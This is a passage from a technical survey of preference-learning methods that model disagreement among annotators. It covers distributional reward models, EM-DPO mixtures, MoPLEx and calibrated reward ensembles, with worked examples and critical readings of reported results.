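| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The gain of 11.2 percentage points on PRISM is the paper's main result, but Gamma did much worse than DPO on Anthropic HH, and a fuller set of results in the appendix is less favourable. In the appendix, Gamma scores 64.0% on PRISM with Pythia and DPO 58.7%, a gain of only 5.3 points. LogNormal falls from 69.6% to 65.3% on Anthropic HH with the same model, whereas the main results show an improvement. A LogNormal distribution kept fixed throughout training scored higher on PRISM with Pythia (63.5%) than one that adapted to the data at the learning rate used for the main results (61.0%). The benefit may therefore come from a more forgiving loss rather than from learning how much people vary.

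Imai and colleagues also propose using the variance of κ to measure how much preferences differ within a dataset. The variance fell quickly on Anthropic HH and more slowly on PRISM and Community Alignment, which had larger and more varied groups of annotators. But errors and unclear prompts could also raise the variance, and MixDPO cannot distinguish their effects from real disagreement because it does not track who cast which vote.

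### When model-generated votes can stand in for people

Most experiments on soft labels and margins in preference training used votes from language models, because few datasets have enough human votes per pair. Ten samples from one model are more like one person answering ten times than ten people answering once each. These samples measure the model's uncertainty, which matches the division among people only if the model has learned to be uncertain where people disagree.

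The sampling settings also affect the apparent split. Padmakumar and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which discards the least likely options once the others add up to at least 90% of the probability. If the model names its choice straight away and gives one answer a probability of 92%, all ten votes will be the same, and the split will not reflect the remaining 8%.

Taking more samples doesn't solve this. In *Judging with Confidence*, the language model Gemma-2-9B judged each pair ten times, and its vote fractions had a mean squared error of 0.125 against the target shares. With 30 judgements the error was 0.122. Reading the model's probabilities directly gave 0.116, and rescaling their log-odds by a single number fitted to held-out data reduced this to 0.084. Extensive training reduced it to 0.076, which is still a typical error of 28 percentage points. Some of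 that error is noise in the targets, which came from ten votes each. Those votes were cast by another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, playing randomly chosen personas, so the study shows that one model can learn to predict another's votes but not that either can predict people's votes.

*What Majority Labels Hide* reports a comparison with human votes in which asking language models for a vote count, or for the judgements of individual annotators, did not consistently match people better than asking for a single verdict. Padmakumar and colleagues themselves say the evidence is mixed on whether models can approximate the variety of human preferences, and warn that synthetic votes may misrepresent some groups.

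A developer can check calibration without collecting many votes on any one pair. If a model predicts that one response in each of 400 pairs will get 70% of the vote, and one randomly chosen person votes on each pair, about 280 of those votes should go to the response the model favors, give or take 18. The voters need to come from the population that the finished model will serve. The check should also be repeated for different topics and groups, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall result.

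Model votes that pass this test are reasonable for setting margins or giving contested pairs less weight, where a moderate error changes only how much a pair matters. Using them as soft labels is riskier, because the reward model then learns the error as if it were people's preference. Model votes are least suitable for deciding whether people disagree with each other or are individually unsure.

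## Giving each answer a spread of scores

Training on vote shares gives each answer a single score, so a small gap between two scores can mean people are divided or the two answers are about equally good. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their theorem on Borda count, gives each answer a distribution of scores instead. Its spread represents how much the answer's value varies with the hidden context, such as who is judging the answer or which quality they think they should judge.

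### How the two versions work

In the simpler version, the reward model has two outputs for each answer: a mean, m, and a standard deviation, s. Training assumes that each comparison draws a score for each answer from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with that mean and standard deviation, and that the higher score wins. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, so

P(a beats b) = Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

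Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gives the recorded winner.

Suppose answer a's score has mean m = 1 and standard deviation s = 0.5, and answer b's has m = 0 and s = 2. The means differ by 1 and the square root of the summed variances is about 2.06, so a wins with probability Φ(0.485), or about 0.69. If both standard deviations were 0.5 and the means stayed the same, a would win with probability 0.92.

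An answer that sometimes beats much better answers and sometimes loses to much worse ones is best fit by a large standard deviation (s). For example, answer b wins 7% of the time against a rival with m = 3 and s = 0.5, but it would win only about once in 90,000 comparisons if its own s were 0.5. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this pattern because it adds the same amount of noise to every answer, so it can only move the answers' scores closer together.

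The other version, called categorical, replaces the normal distribution with ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, and the model gives each answer a probability for each score. The chance that a beats b is the total probability of the combinations where a scores higher, plus half the probability of a tie. An answer that people either love or hate can have half its probability at each end, whereas a normal distribution would put most of it in the middle. To stabilise training, Siththaranjan and colleagues added a small bonus for spreading the probability out, so some of this version's spread comes from the training method rather than the data.

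Neither version measures how little data the model has seen. If 10,000 people split evenly over an answer, the evidence is plentiful, but the distribution should still be wide. And even if everyone agrees about an answer in an unfamiliar style, the model's score for it could be badly wrong. For unfamiliar answers that the reward model may overrate, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) recommends lowering the reward wherever the model is uncertain. Earlier work did this by training several reward models and combining their scores. A spread that represents disagreement between people can't replace this penalty.

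### Detecting mixed objectives

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 without indicating which objective each label referred to. Most prompts in the harmlessness data try to provoke harmful replies, so a model could still infer the objective from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original label, it agreed with that label only 63% of the time. The test therefore shows whether the method can detect a deliberately strengthened conflict in fairly noisy labels.

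To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, they adapted r², the share of variation that a regression explains:

r² = variance of m across answers / (variance of m across answers + average of s²)

An r² of 1 means hidden context has no effect on the scores. For the two answers in the example above, the variance of the means is 0.25 and the average of s² is 2.125, so r² is about 0.11.

The mean-and-deviation model had an r² of 0.89 when trained only on helpfulness labels, 0.77 when trained only on harmlessness labels, and 0.53 when trained on both. The categorical model's values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models detected the mixture, since r² was lowest when the labels were combined. But there is no general threshold for a worrying r², because the mean-and-deviation model had 0.53 on the combined labels and the categorical model had the same value on harmlessness labels alone. A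 low r² also doesn't show whether people want different things or choose carelessly, because both count as hidden context.

### Scoring by a low quantile

A developer can use the spread to avoid answers that some people would strongly object to. The reward becomes a low quantile instead of the mean, such as the score that an answer falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, this is m − 2.33s. Suppose a harmful reply has m = 1 and s = 2, while a refusal has m = 0 and s = 0.5. The harmful reply has the higher mean, but its 1% quantile is about −3.7, compared with −1.2 for the refusal, so the refusal gets the higher reward.

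Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving help it should refuse. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. For each prompt, the reward models scored one safe reply and one harmful reply. The researchers also measured how often each model agreed with people about which of two replies to an ordinary prompt was more helpful. These are the results for models trained on both objectives:

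| Reward model | Score used | Harmful reply ranked above safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the low quantile, both distributional models did worse than the standard one, so the improvement came entirely from how the researchers used the distributions. With the low quantile, the categorical model ranked the harmful reply first about half as often as the standard model did, but its helpfulness accuracy was 2 percentage points lower.

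A standard model trained only on harmlessness labels made this mistake 3.7% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 49.5%, about the same as guessing. If developers know whether each label refers to helpfulness or harmlessness, they can train a separate reward model for each objective and combine the two. Low-quantile scoring is more useful when nobody recorded the objective, for example because annotators understood the instructions differently. The researchers only ranked existing replies and did not train a chatbot on these rewards.

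Choosing answers by a low quantile protects people who would dislike an answer, but not people who would lose out without it. In the Pell Grant example, most users lose 1 unit of value if the answer mentions the grant, so that answer's 1% quantile is −1 and the standard answer, which scores 0, is chosen. Using a normal distribution makes this worse. Even with the correct mean of 1.2 and standard deviation of 4.4, its 1% quantile is about −9, although nobody loses more than 1. The large benefit to a minority widens the curve in both directions, so it appears as a risk of large losses.

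### Other shapes and other data

Later designs change the shape of the distribution or the data used to learn it. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts people's judgements into categories. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) predicts quantiles, and *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lets the distribution take any shape. All three rely mainly on judgements of single answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* keep comparisons but add coarse labels for each answer's quality.

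| Design | Output for each answer | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Mean and standard deviation, or ten probabilities | Comparisons |
| Li and colleagues | Share of people in each of six categories | Category shares, simulated by a language model |
| Dorka | 19 quantiles for each of 19 attributes | Ratings, plus comparisons to weight the attributes |
| Wang and colleagues | Random draws from a distribution of any shape | Ratings on 19 attributes, or comparisons |
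| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Probabilities of the ratings 1 to 9 | Comparisons, with optional quality labels |
| *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* | Mean and standard deviation | Vote shares, plus two quality labels per answer |

Li and colleagues' six categories combine three levels of helpfulness with a label of harmless or harmful. Each category has a fixed reward, from 1 for helpful and harmless down to −3 for unhelpful and harmful. The loss is an optimal-transport distance, which is the smallest total movement of probability between categories that turns the predicted distribution into the real one, with each amount moved weighted by the difference between the two categories' rewards.

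For example, suppose 90% of people find an answer helpful and harmless, and 10% find it moderately helpful and harmless, which has a reward of 0.5. One prediction wrongly puts the 10% in "not helpful, harmless", which has a reward of −1, and another puts them in "not helpful, harmful", which has a reward of −3. Cross-entropy penalises the two errors equally. The transport cost is 0.15 (0.1 × 1.5) for the first error and 0.35 (0.1 × 3.5) for the second, so the more serious error gets the larger penalty. But "helpful, harmful" also has a reward of −1, so mistaking it for "not helpful, harmless" has a transport cost of zero.

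In one test, human judges chose between replies from five models. They picked the reply from the model trained with the optimal-transport loss 29.7% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the model trained with a standard reward model. A distributional model trained with cross-entropy got only 17.8%, so the choice of loss seems to have mattered more than using a distribution. The people represented in the training data were personas played by a commercial language model. Li and colleagues reduced each distribution to its average reward before training the policy, so the policy's training used no information about disagreement.

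Dorka's model estimates the rating that 5% of ratings fall below, the rating that 10% fall below, and so on up to 95%. For the 5% quantile, the loss adds 0.95 for each point by which the prediction is too high and 0.05 for each point by which it is too low. The loss is therefore lowest when 5% of ratings fall below the prediction. A separate network weights attributes such as helpfulness and safety according to the prompt, and the model takes the weighted average of their quantiles at each level. This can hide a conflict between attributes. If everyone rates a reply 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the two have equal weight, every combined quantile is 0.5 and the spread is zero.

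The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with one correct choice each. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts single numbers, scored 90.8. Dorka also trained two chatbots, one on the average reward and one on a formula that heavily penalises low scores. The second chatbot's replies had higher scores at the low quantiles and about the same average. These scores came from the same reward model used in training, so they don't show whether people would have objected less to the second chatbot's replies.

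*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* has a language model rate an answer from 1 to 9 and reads the probability it gives to each digit. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the preferred answer gets the higher rating. Comparisons alone don't determine what a 7 means, so the paper adds labels of bad (1 to 3), normal (4 to 6) and good (7 to 9), and trains the model to put most of its probability in the matching range.

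Replacing this loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered benchmark scores by 1.1 to 2.1 points. The quality labels reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's average calibration error from 10.6% to 5.2% but didn't improve its overall score, which was 74.2 without them and 73.9 with them. The paper interprets a wide distribution both as low confidence and as disagreement between annotators. Good calibration supports the first interpretation but provides little evidence for the second.

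### Checking the spread against human ratings

Wang and colleagues' model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a reward remains. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution of rewards that can have any number of peaks. They checked whether the distribution matches people's disagreement by comparing it with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2, because a benchmark with one correct choice per pair can't show this.

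For helpfulness, the predicted distributions were an average of 0.80 points from the human ones on a five-point scale, measured by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. Using the same overall distribution for every answer gave an average distance of 1.03. For correctness, the model did better than the overall distribution on this measure but slightly worse on two other measures. The model picked up some disagreement between raters but often predicted it where there was little. It predicted separate peaks for 63% of the answers that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by no more than a point.

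*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports similarly modest results. Across three datasets, predicted variance correlated with the variance in human ratings at about 0.3 to 0.45, and the predictions clustered around the middle of the range. Models that predicted the full distribution of ratings often did better than those trained to predict variance directly, which may have overfitted to noise.

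Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that the spread is more useful for deciding when to trust a reward model than for choosing between answers. Leaving out the 30% of comparisons whose outcomes were most uncertain raised accuracy on pairs judged for helpfulness from 80.8% to 88.1%. When the model had to choose every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved its scores by only 0.06 to 0.38 points.

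### Fixing the scale with anchors

If a model learns only from comparisons, the scale of its means and standard deviations is arbitrary. Adding the same number to every mean leaves all the win probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every mean and standard deviation. These changes can differ between prompts because people compare only answers to the same prompt. A standard deviation of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't prove that people disagree more about the first. Rescaling preserves the ranking of answers to a given prompt but changes the size of the rewards, and so their weight relative to the KL penalty. The categorical version has a similar problem because its loss depends only on which score is higher, so the ten scores need not be evenly spaced.

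*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* fixes the scale with two extra labels per answer, called anchors. They record whether the answer's value reaches a low threshold, t₁, and a high threshold, t₂. The model predicts these outcomes with probabilities

Φ((m − t₁)/s) and Φ((m − t₂)/s)

If both probabilities are known, they give two equations for the two unknowns, m and s. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people put an answer above −1 and 50% put it above 1, then m is 1 and s is about 2. If 98% put it above −1 instead, m is still 1 but s is about 1. Training minimises the soft-label loss on comparisons plus a weighted loss on the anchors.

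The paper tested this with the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. After training on MultiPref, a plain mean-and-deviation model reached 73.2% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same vote shares. The anchored models reached 78.4% to 82.1%. They also sustained answer quality better in reinforcement learning, as judged by a separate reward model. With the plain model as the reward, quality soon fell. But on PPE-Preference, a benchmark based on people's choices, one anchored model trained on MultiPref scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for the Bradley-Terry model.

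The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, not from groups of people. They therefore tie the scale to one model's judgments and don't measure what share of people would put an answer above each threshold. The labels also gave the anchored models information that the others lacked. Changing the scale doesn't affect which of two answers has the higher mean, so at least some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from this extra information. Giving the Bradley-Terry model the same labels would help separate the two effects.

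### When the same people like the same answers

Anchors can't supply information about who likes which answers. Suppose replies *a* and *b* both contain a joke. Half of all users enjoy jokes and value *b* at 1, the other half value it at −1, and everyone values *a* 0.1 more than *b*, so everyone chooses *a*. Now suppose the jokes are on different subjects, and the people who enjoy one dislike the other. Votes then split evenly. Each reply has the same distribution of values in both cases, so independent draws from these distributions predict that *a* wins 75% of the time in both, when it actually wins 100% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

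Training on the votes can even assign the disagreement to the wrong reply. This happens when a reply without a joke, c, is added to the earlier case in which the same people enjoy both jokes. Everyone values c at 0, and it splits the vote evenly with a and with b, while a always beats b. A model that gives each reply a separate distribution can match all three results only if c scores below both jokes half of the time and above both the other half, which gives the widest spread to the one reply that everyone values equally. To avoid this, a model has to represent jointly the scores that the same people would give to different replies.

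## Fitting several reward functions to the same data

Each reward function scores every answer from one point of view, so a set of them can represent which answers the same people like. Two are enough for the example in which the same people enjoy both jokes. The first gives *a*, *b* and *c* scores of 1.1, 1 and 0, and the second gives them −0.9, −1 and 0. Both rank *a* above *b*, but the first ranks both jokes above *c* and the second ranks *c* above both, which matches how people disagree.

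Mixture models fit a set of reward functions by assuming that the population consists of a few user types and inferring which type each person probably belongs to. Pairwise calibration doesn't use types. It requires only that, for each pair of responses, the proportion of reward functions that prefer each response matches the proportion of people who do.

### Mixture models

In a mixture model, each user type k has its own reward function, r_k, and makes up a share of the population, η_k. With two types, the chance that a randomly chosen person picks answer a over answer b is

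P(a beats b) = η₁ · sigmoid(r₁(a) − r₁(b)) + η₂ · sigmoid(r₂(a) − r₂(b))

Developers start out knowing neither each person's type nor the reward model for each type, so they estimate both with expectation-maximisation. This standard statistical method begins with a rough guess, then alternates between inferring each person's type from their choices, using the current models, and retraining each type's model on that type's comparisons.

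Chidambaram and colleagues combine this with DPO in a method called EM-DPO. It trains one policy per type, and DPO's formula turns each policy into a reward function. Every round has two steps:

1. **Estimate each annotator's type.** For each type, multiply together the probabilities that its model gives to the choices the annotator made, then multiply by the type's population share. Dividing the result by the total for all types gives the probability that the annotator belongs to that type.
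2. **Retrain the models.** Each type's new share is the average of these probabilities over all annotators. Its model then trains on everyone's comparisons, weighted by how likely each annotator is to belong to the type.

For example, suppose there are two types of annotator with equal shares, and three annotators each choose between a long and a short answer to each of three prompts. The first type's model currently predicts that its members choose the long answer 80% of the time, and the second type's predicts 30%.

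| Annotator's choices | Probability under type 1 | Probability under type 2 | Chance of being type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, long, long | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.3³ = 0.027 | 0.95 |
| Long, long, short | 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.128 | 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.063 | 0.67 |
| Short, short, short | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 0.7³ = 0.343 | 0.02 |

The average of the last column is 0.55, which becomes type 1's new share. With these weights, long answers make up 85% of the choices that train type 1's model and 20% of those that train type 2's. If training fits these percentages exactly, type 1's prediction rises from 80% to 85% and type 2's falls from 30% to 20%. In the next round, the second annotator's chance of being type 1 rises from 0.67 to 0.81.

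The method must start with a different guess for each type. If all the models started out identical, every annotator would be equally likely to belong to each type, and the models would keep receiving the same training. Chidambaram and colleagues start from groups found by k-means, a simple clustering algorithm. They warn that the result depends on the starting point.

It also needs several comparisons from each person, because anonymous pairs can't identify types. Suppose each person makes only one comparison and 55% choose the long answer. If the algorithm starts with two equally common types that choose it 80% and 30% of the time, they already predict 55%, so another round changes nothing. The same happens if the types start at 100% and 10%, or both at 55%.

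Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who each answered 32 poll questions according to the distribution of answers in their country. The algorithm didn't know anyone's country. For each country, the researchers reported results from the fitted model that suited it best. Accuracy averaged 73.5% over the four countries, compared with 73.0% for a single DPO model and 74.0% for separate models trained with the countries known. Since even training with the countries known added only one percentage point, we can learn little from this test about how well EM-DPO identifies the groups. Its reward gaps between preferred and rejected answers were 29% to 39% wider than the single model's, but this doesn't mean it predicted preferences more accurately.

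The developer has to choose the number of types. In these experiments, reward gaps on validation data peaked at four types or grew only slightly with more, so the researchers used four. They also used four in their simulation of personality types, although it contained only three.

### Combining the models for each type

If a user has made enough comparisons to reveal their type, the developer can give them that type's policy. For everyone else, Chidambaram and colleagues train one shared policy, aiming not to leave any type much worse off. They define a type's regret as the average reward it would get from its own policy minus the average reward from the shared one. Each type's policy also serves as its reward model, so measuring regret requires no more human data.

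The procedure starts with equal weights for all types. It trains the shared policy with DPO for a few batches, weighting each annotator's comparisons by the weights of the types they probably belong to. It then measures each type's regret, increases the weights of the types with the most regret, and repeats. The aim is to minimize the largest regret, whereas max-min training raises the lowest reward any type receives.

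In the poll experiment, the largest regret was 1.73 for the shared policy, 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for an equal mix of the types' policies. In the personality experiment, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. The equal mix did worse in both experiments than ordinary DPO, which uses no types, so how developers combine the policies matters a great deal. However, these regrets are relative to the fitted types, so they would not show harm to a group that the types fail to capture.

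### Fitting types to longer rankings

Longer rankings show which preferences the same people hold. Suppose half of a population rank four answers in the order a, b, c, d, and the other half rank them b, a, d, c. In a second population, half rank them a, b, d, c, and the other half rank them b, a, c, d. If people rank only two or three of the answers, both populations produce the same results. Only rankings of all four show whether the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d.

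In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fit mixtures to rankings of any length. They use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices in which a person picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each pick follows the Bradley-Terry model, extended to choices among several answers.

*MoPLEx* shows that a mixture of k types is not identifiable from rankings of fewer than 2k answers, so four types would need rankings of at least eight. This is compatible with the theorem that choices among three answers identify the whole distribution of people's reward weights, because that theorem assumes that rewards depend on known features, which link people's choices across many sets of answers. The result in *MoPLEx* concerns a single set of answers, to which each type can give any scores.

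Few datasets contain rankings of eight answers. MoPLEx therefore has the starting model write extra answers and places them below the ones people ranked, without ordering them among themselves. As a check, the researchers scored the extra answers with models trained on the real rankings. Over 81% scored below the existing answers, and none came in the top two.

It isn't clear why adding generated answers should help to find types, since nobody judged them and they come last in every ranking. Li and colleagues prove that the longer rankings can identify the types, but the proof relies on how often people would put the generated answers near the top, and the padded data contain no such rankings.

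Scoring every answer with every type's model also takes a lot of computation. MoPLEx computes exact scores for only a few answers and estimates the rest from how the score changes with the model's input. The reported error is less than 5%, but this is the square of the relative error, so a typical score may be off by up to 22%. The approximation still seems good enough for training, since exact scores raised ranking accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.6% on one dataset. It also halved the memory required.

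The researchers tested MoPLEx with a 0.6-billion-parameter model on two datasets. In UltraFeedback, the "types" were four criteria for judging answers: helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. In Persona, they were 12 simulated people of different ages, sexes and races. The methods had to work out which type each ranking came from and predict how that type would order pairs of answers.

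| Result | UltraFeedback, 4 types | Persona, 12 types |
|---|---|---|
| Type identified correctly, MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |
| Type identified correctly, best mixture fitted to pairs | 27.2% | 19.6% |
| Pairs ordered correctly, MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Pairs ordered correctly, best mixture fitted to pairs | 60.6% | 53.2% |
| Pairs ordered correctly, best single model | 63.3% | 57.7% |

The mixtures fitted to pairs, including EM-DPO, ordered pairs less accurately than a single model on both datasets, so a mixture that finds the wrong types can be worse than no mixture. The test probably understates what EM-DPO can do, because MoPLEx assigns a type to each ranking separately, while EM-DPO is meant to pool many choices by the same person.

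On UltraFeedback, MoPLEx ordered pairs correctly 75.0% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70.7% without the extra answers and to 65.5% with one type instead of four, so the gains on this dataset come mostly from using a mixture.

The Persona result is harder to interpret. Each original ranking covers only two answers, so it has two possible outcomes, and a method can match each outcome to only one type. If 12 equally common types judged the same pairs, no method could identify the right type more than 17% of the time. A figure of 57% suggests that the prompts or answers themselves contained clues about which type made the ranking. Neither dataset shows whether MoPLEx can find real groups of people.

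### Matching the vote shares

Halpern and colleagues start from anonymous votes, with several people judging each pair of answers, and look for a small set, or ensemble, of reward functions that reproduces the vote shares. They don't try to recover groups. Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For a pair of answers a and b, let p be the share of votes for a, and let q be the total weight of the functions that score a above b. The ensemble is perfectly calibrated if q equals p on every pair. Its calibration error is the average of (q − p)² over pairs of answers that the starting model might produce.

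Each function counts fully for the answer it scores higher, even if the gap is tiny. This differs from a mixture model, in which each type can choose either answer with some probability. Halpern and colleagues chose this definition partly because it is easier to work with, and partly because a policy trained with a small β nearly always gives the higher-scoring of two answers anyway.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a and 40% prefer b. A single function has to rank one answer higher. If it ranks a higher, then q is 1 and the squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it ranks b higher, the error is 0.6² = 0.36. Two functions, one ranking a higher with weight 0.6 and the other ranking b higher with weight 0.4, have no error. In general, the squared error of a single deterministic function is at least (1 − p)², where p is the share of people in the majority.

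### How many functions it takes

However large the population, an ensemble of 1/(4ε) reward functions, rounded up, is enough to match the vote shares with a squared error of at most ε. The proof uses an ensemble built by picking k people at random and giving each person's reward function equal weight, which makes it a poll of k people. If a share p of the population prefers one response in a pair, the poll's expected squared error on that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). Since the average error over all possible polls is within this bound, at least one poll's error must be too.

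Twenty-five functions are therefore enough to reduce the error to 0.01, or about 10 percentage points on a typical pair, and 100 are enough to reduce it to 5 points. The proof shows that such an ensemble exists but gives no practical way to find it, because developers never see anyone's complete reward function.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble can be hard even with one prompt and exact vote shares for every pair of answers. With ten answers, some ensemble of at most 46 reward functions matches all the shares. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding such an ensemble is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for large numbers of answers unless P = NP.

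Finding an ensemble of reward functions that matches a set of vote shares is difficult because the shares have to be consistent with one another. Suppose 70% of people prefer a to b, 70% prefer b to c, and 70% prefer c to a. No group of people with consistent rankings could vote this way, because each person can agree with at most two of the three statements, so the shares can add up to at most 200%, and these add up to 210%. With many answers there are far more constraints of this kind. An efficient way to find ensembles could also be used to check which sets of vote shares are possible, and that would solve the known NP-hard problem of ordering items while breaking as few pairwise requirements as possible.

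### Removing outliers

An ensemble can match the vote shares and still contain a reward function that nearly everyone would object to. Halpern and colleagues measure this by how often a function disagrees with a randomly chosen person about a random pair. They call a function an outlier if its disagreement rate is above

t × (the lowest rate any function could achieve) + (t + 1) × √ε

where the developer chooses t, which must be at least 2. They prove that outliers make up at most 1/(t − 1) of the ensemble's weight. Removing them leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(t − 1))². The developer can do this by comparing the functions with one another, without collecting more votes.

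This works well when people mostly agree. Suppose the best function disagrees with people 5% of the time, and the ensemble's error is 0.0004, or about 2 percentage points. With t = 11, an outlier is a function that disagrees with people more than 79% of the time. Such functions have at most a tenth of the weight, and removing them raises the typical error to no more than 12 points.

The guarantee is much weaker when people are divided. In MultiPref, even a function that always matches the majority disagrees with 37% of votes. If t is 2.7 or more, the cutoff is then around 100% or higher, so nothing counts as an outlier. With a lower t, the theorem allows outliers to hold more than half of the weight. Removing them may discard much less of the weight in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

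An outlier reward function is not necessarily harmful. It may disagree with most people because it represents a small minority with unusual tastes, and removing it would then remove that minority's preferences.

### Building the ensemble in stages

Since finding exact solutions is infeasible, Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time. They train the first on the vote shares, using squared error instead of the Bradley-Terry loss. They then calculate the residual for each pair, which is the vote share minus the ensemble's current prediction, and train the next model to match it. After adding that model, they adjust all the weights to minimise the error on the training data.

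On a 60/40 pair, a first model that favours a predicts 1, so the residual is −0.4. If the training data include each pair in both orders, the second model's loss is lowest when it predicts a 10% chance that a wins. The best prediction is 40% on a 90/10 pair and 50% on a unanimous pair. The second model's predictions therefore oppose the first model's most strongly where people were most divided. For the 60/40 pair alone, the best weights for the two models are 0.6 and 0.4.

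The researchers built ensembles of up to eight reward models from the language model Llama-3-8B. They used the datasets MultiPref, HelpSteer2, Reddit TL;DR and PersonalLLM. The annotators in PersonalLLM are ten existing reward models, so its 263,256 pairs measure disagreement among those models, not among people.

Ensembles of two to four models were enough to beat the best possible deterministic function on every dataset, when tested on prompts they had not trained on. Improvements tapered off at around six models. The deterministic function is stronger than any real one because it always picks the answer the majority chose.

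In another respect, the baseline is easy to beat. A deterministic function can predict only 0 or 1, so predicting an even split on every pair gives a lower squared error whenever the average majority share is below 75%, as it is in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Reddit TL;DR, where people agreed more often, is a more demanding test. Halpern and colleagues do not compare their ensembles with a single reward model that predicts probabilities. Such a model could also predict 0.6 on a 60/40 pair and have no error, but it would give developers only one reward function to train a policy on.

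Some of the measured error comes from the small number of votes. If four people judge each 60/40 pair, even a perfectly calibrated ensemble has an average squared error of 0.06 against their votes. This sampling noise adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected error, so it doesn't change which one has the lowest. Halpern and colleagues also prove that smaller ensembles need less data before their training error reliably predicts their error on new pairs.

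To see whether the reward models differed, the researchers had them rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed noticeably, though least among the models trained on Reddit TL;DR. In the published examples, which the researchers picked by hand, the top-ranked answers differed more in tone and length than in substance. On whether the Bible is based on facts, one model's top answer emphasised spiritual guidance, another's distinguished history from symbolism, and a third's was a single short sentence, but all three were neutral. The researchers used the reward models only to pick the best of the 100 answers, not to train separate policies.

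### Whether the groups are real

A mixture model rests on a stronger assumption than a calibrated ensemble, namely that certain people share a reward function and will continue to. But people's individual choices aren't very stable. In the retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, only 68% of all choices favoured the same answer as before. A few comparisons are therefore weak evidence of anyone's type, although lasting types could still exist, since a mixture model allows for inconsistent choices by the same person.

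Fitted types may not correspond to recognisable groups either. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) grouped annotators by how they judged whether tweets were sexist, and found no significant link between group membership and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) did find demographic differences. A language model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Types based on behaviour can still predict choices well, but a developer should check who belongs to a type before labelling it "older users".

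Calibrated ensembles avoid this problem because their functions aren't meant to represent groups, but a single function may therefore combine views that no person holds. Suppose 40% of people want shorter answers and 40% want fewer refusals. A function trained on the residuals could favor both, even if nobody wants both. An ensemble can also make noise look like differences of opinion. If everyone is unsure about a pair and chooses response a 60% of the time, a mixture model can represent this with one type, but a calibrated ensemble needs functions that rank the pair differently.

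Matching every pairwise vote share also doesn't determine how often each answer is produced when there are three or more. In the earlier example of long, medium and short summaries, every pairwise vote is tied. One calibrated ensemble has two equally weighted functions, one ranking the summaries from longest to shortest and the other from shortest to longest. Another has six equally weighted functions, one for each possible order. Both match every vote share exactly. If a developer trains a sharply optimised policy on each function and picks one at random for each request, the first ensemble never produces a medium summary, while the second produces one a third of the time.

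The choice between the two approaches often depends on the available data. EM-DPO requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but one person's judgment per pair is enough. Pairwise calibration requires several votes per pair, but no record of who cast them.

Both approaches work poorly when people's tastes vary independently. Someone may share one type's preference for short answers and another type's dislike of refusals, and so fit neither type. Covering every combination of ten yes-or-no tastes would take 1,024 types, and most would have too few members to train a model on.

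## Fitting a reward function to each person

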